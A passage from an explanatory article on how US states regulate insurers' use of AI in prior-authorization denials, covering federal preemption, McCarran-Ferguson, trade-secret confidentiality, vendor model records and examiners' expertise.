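In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so insurers still have to obey state rules on AI denials unless Congress or a court overrides them.

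Trump's warning doesn't seem to have discouraged legislators much. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled. Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws on AI or reviewers' judgment in prior authorization in 2026. According to Mondaq, the competing proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon.

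State insurance regulators also have a defence against federal preemption that other state agencies lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute doesn't normally displace a state law that regulates insurance unless the federal statute specifically concerns insurance. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* summarises a March 2026 brief in which NAIC relied on this tradition to oppose federal preemption. In NAIC's view, insurers' legal duties stay the same whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision.

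McCarran-Ferguson wouldn't protect state rules if Congress passed an AI law that expressly covered insurance. A court might also decide that a particular state rule regulates software developers rather than insurance. A rule requiring the insurer's medical director to use her own judgment seems safer than one telling a vendor how to build its product, and a rule like Arizona's, which doesn't mention AI, seems safer still.

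### Secrets, vendors and examiners

Insurers can often refuse to show patients how their software works because it is a trade secret. Regulators can get this information more easily, since an insurer can give it to an examiner in confidence. The draft supplement provides for confidentiality to the extent that the requesting state's law does, and instructs regulators to cite the laws that protect the material. ACLI wanted firmer guarantees and proposed applying the confidentiality protections in two NAIC model laws to every response.

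Confidentiality helps examiners get more evidence, but it also keeps others from checking how they use it. If a state accepted a weak explanation for a low override rate, a patient's lawyer or a researcher would have no way to find out. Without exposing anyone's source code, states could publish combined figures such as how many insurers they examined, how many could produce records of overrides, and how many had tested their reviewers.

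A vendor may hold evidence that the insurer has never seen. An insurer can give an examiner the recommendation that appeared on its physician's screen, but only the vendor may know which version of the model produced it or whether somebody had changed a threshold that week. Under version 7.0, examiners may ask how an insurer gets enough information to monitor a third party's model and how it learns of important changes. An insurer whose contract gives it no right to that information can't do either. A state can still hold the insurer responsible, which gives the insurer a reason to negotiate a better contract next time but doesn't recover the missing records.

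The final limit is the examiners' expertise. Many know insurance law and claims handling well but haven't had to judge a language model's summary or design a blind review. The pilot included training, and in August the working group heard a presentation on AI governance from the rating agency AM Best, according to its minutes in NAIC (2026). Such training should help examiners ask about versions, drift and inventories. To decide whether a recommendation was medically wrong, they will also need clinicians, preferably ones who don't work for the insurer.

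A state could do this without a large staff by requiring the insurer to pay outside physicians to review cases the state chooses, without seeing the software's recommendation. Insurers already commonly pay for market conduct examinations. The state's own examiners would need to know enough to choose the sample properly and to notice if someone had left out the difficult cases.
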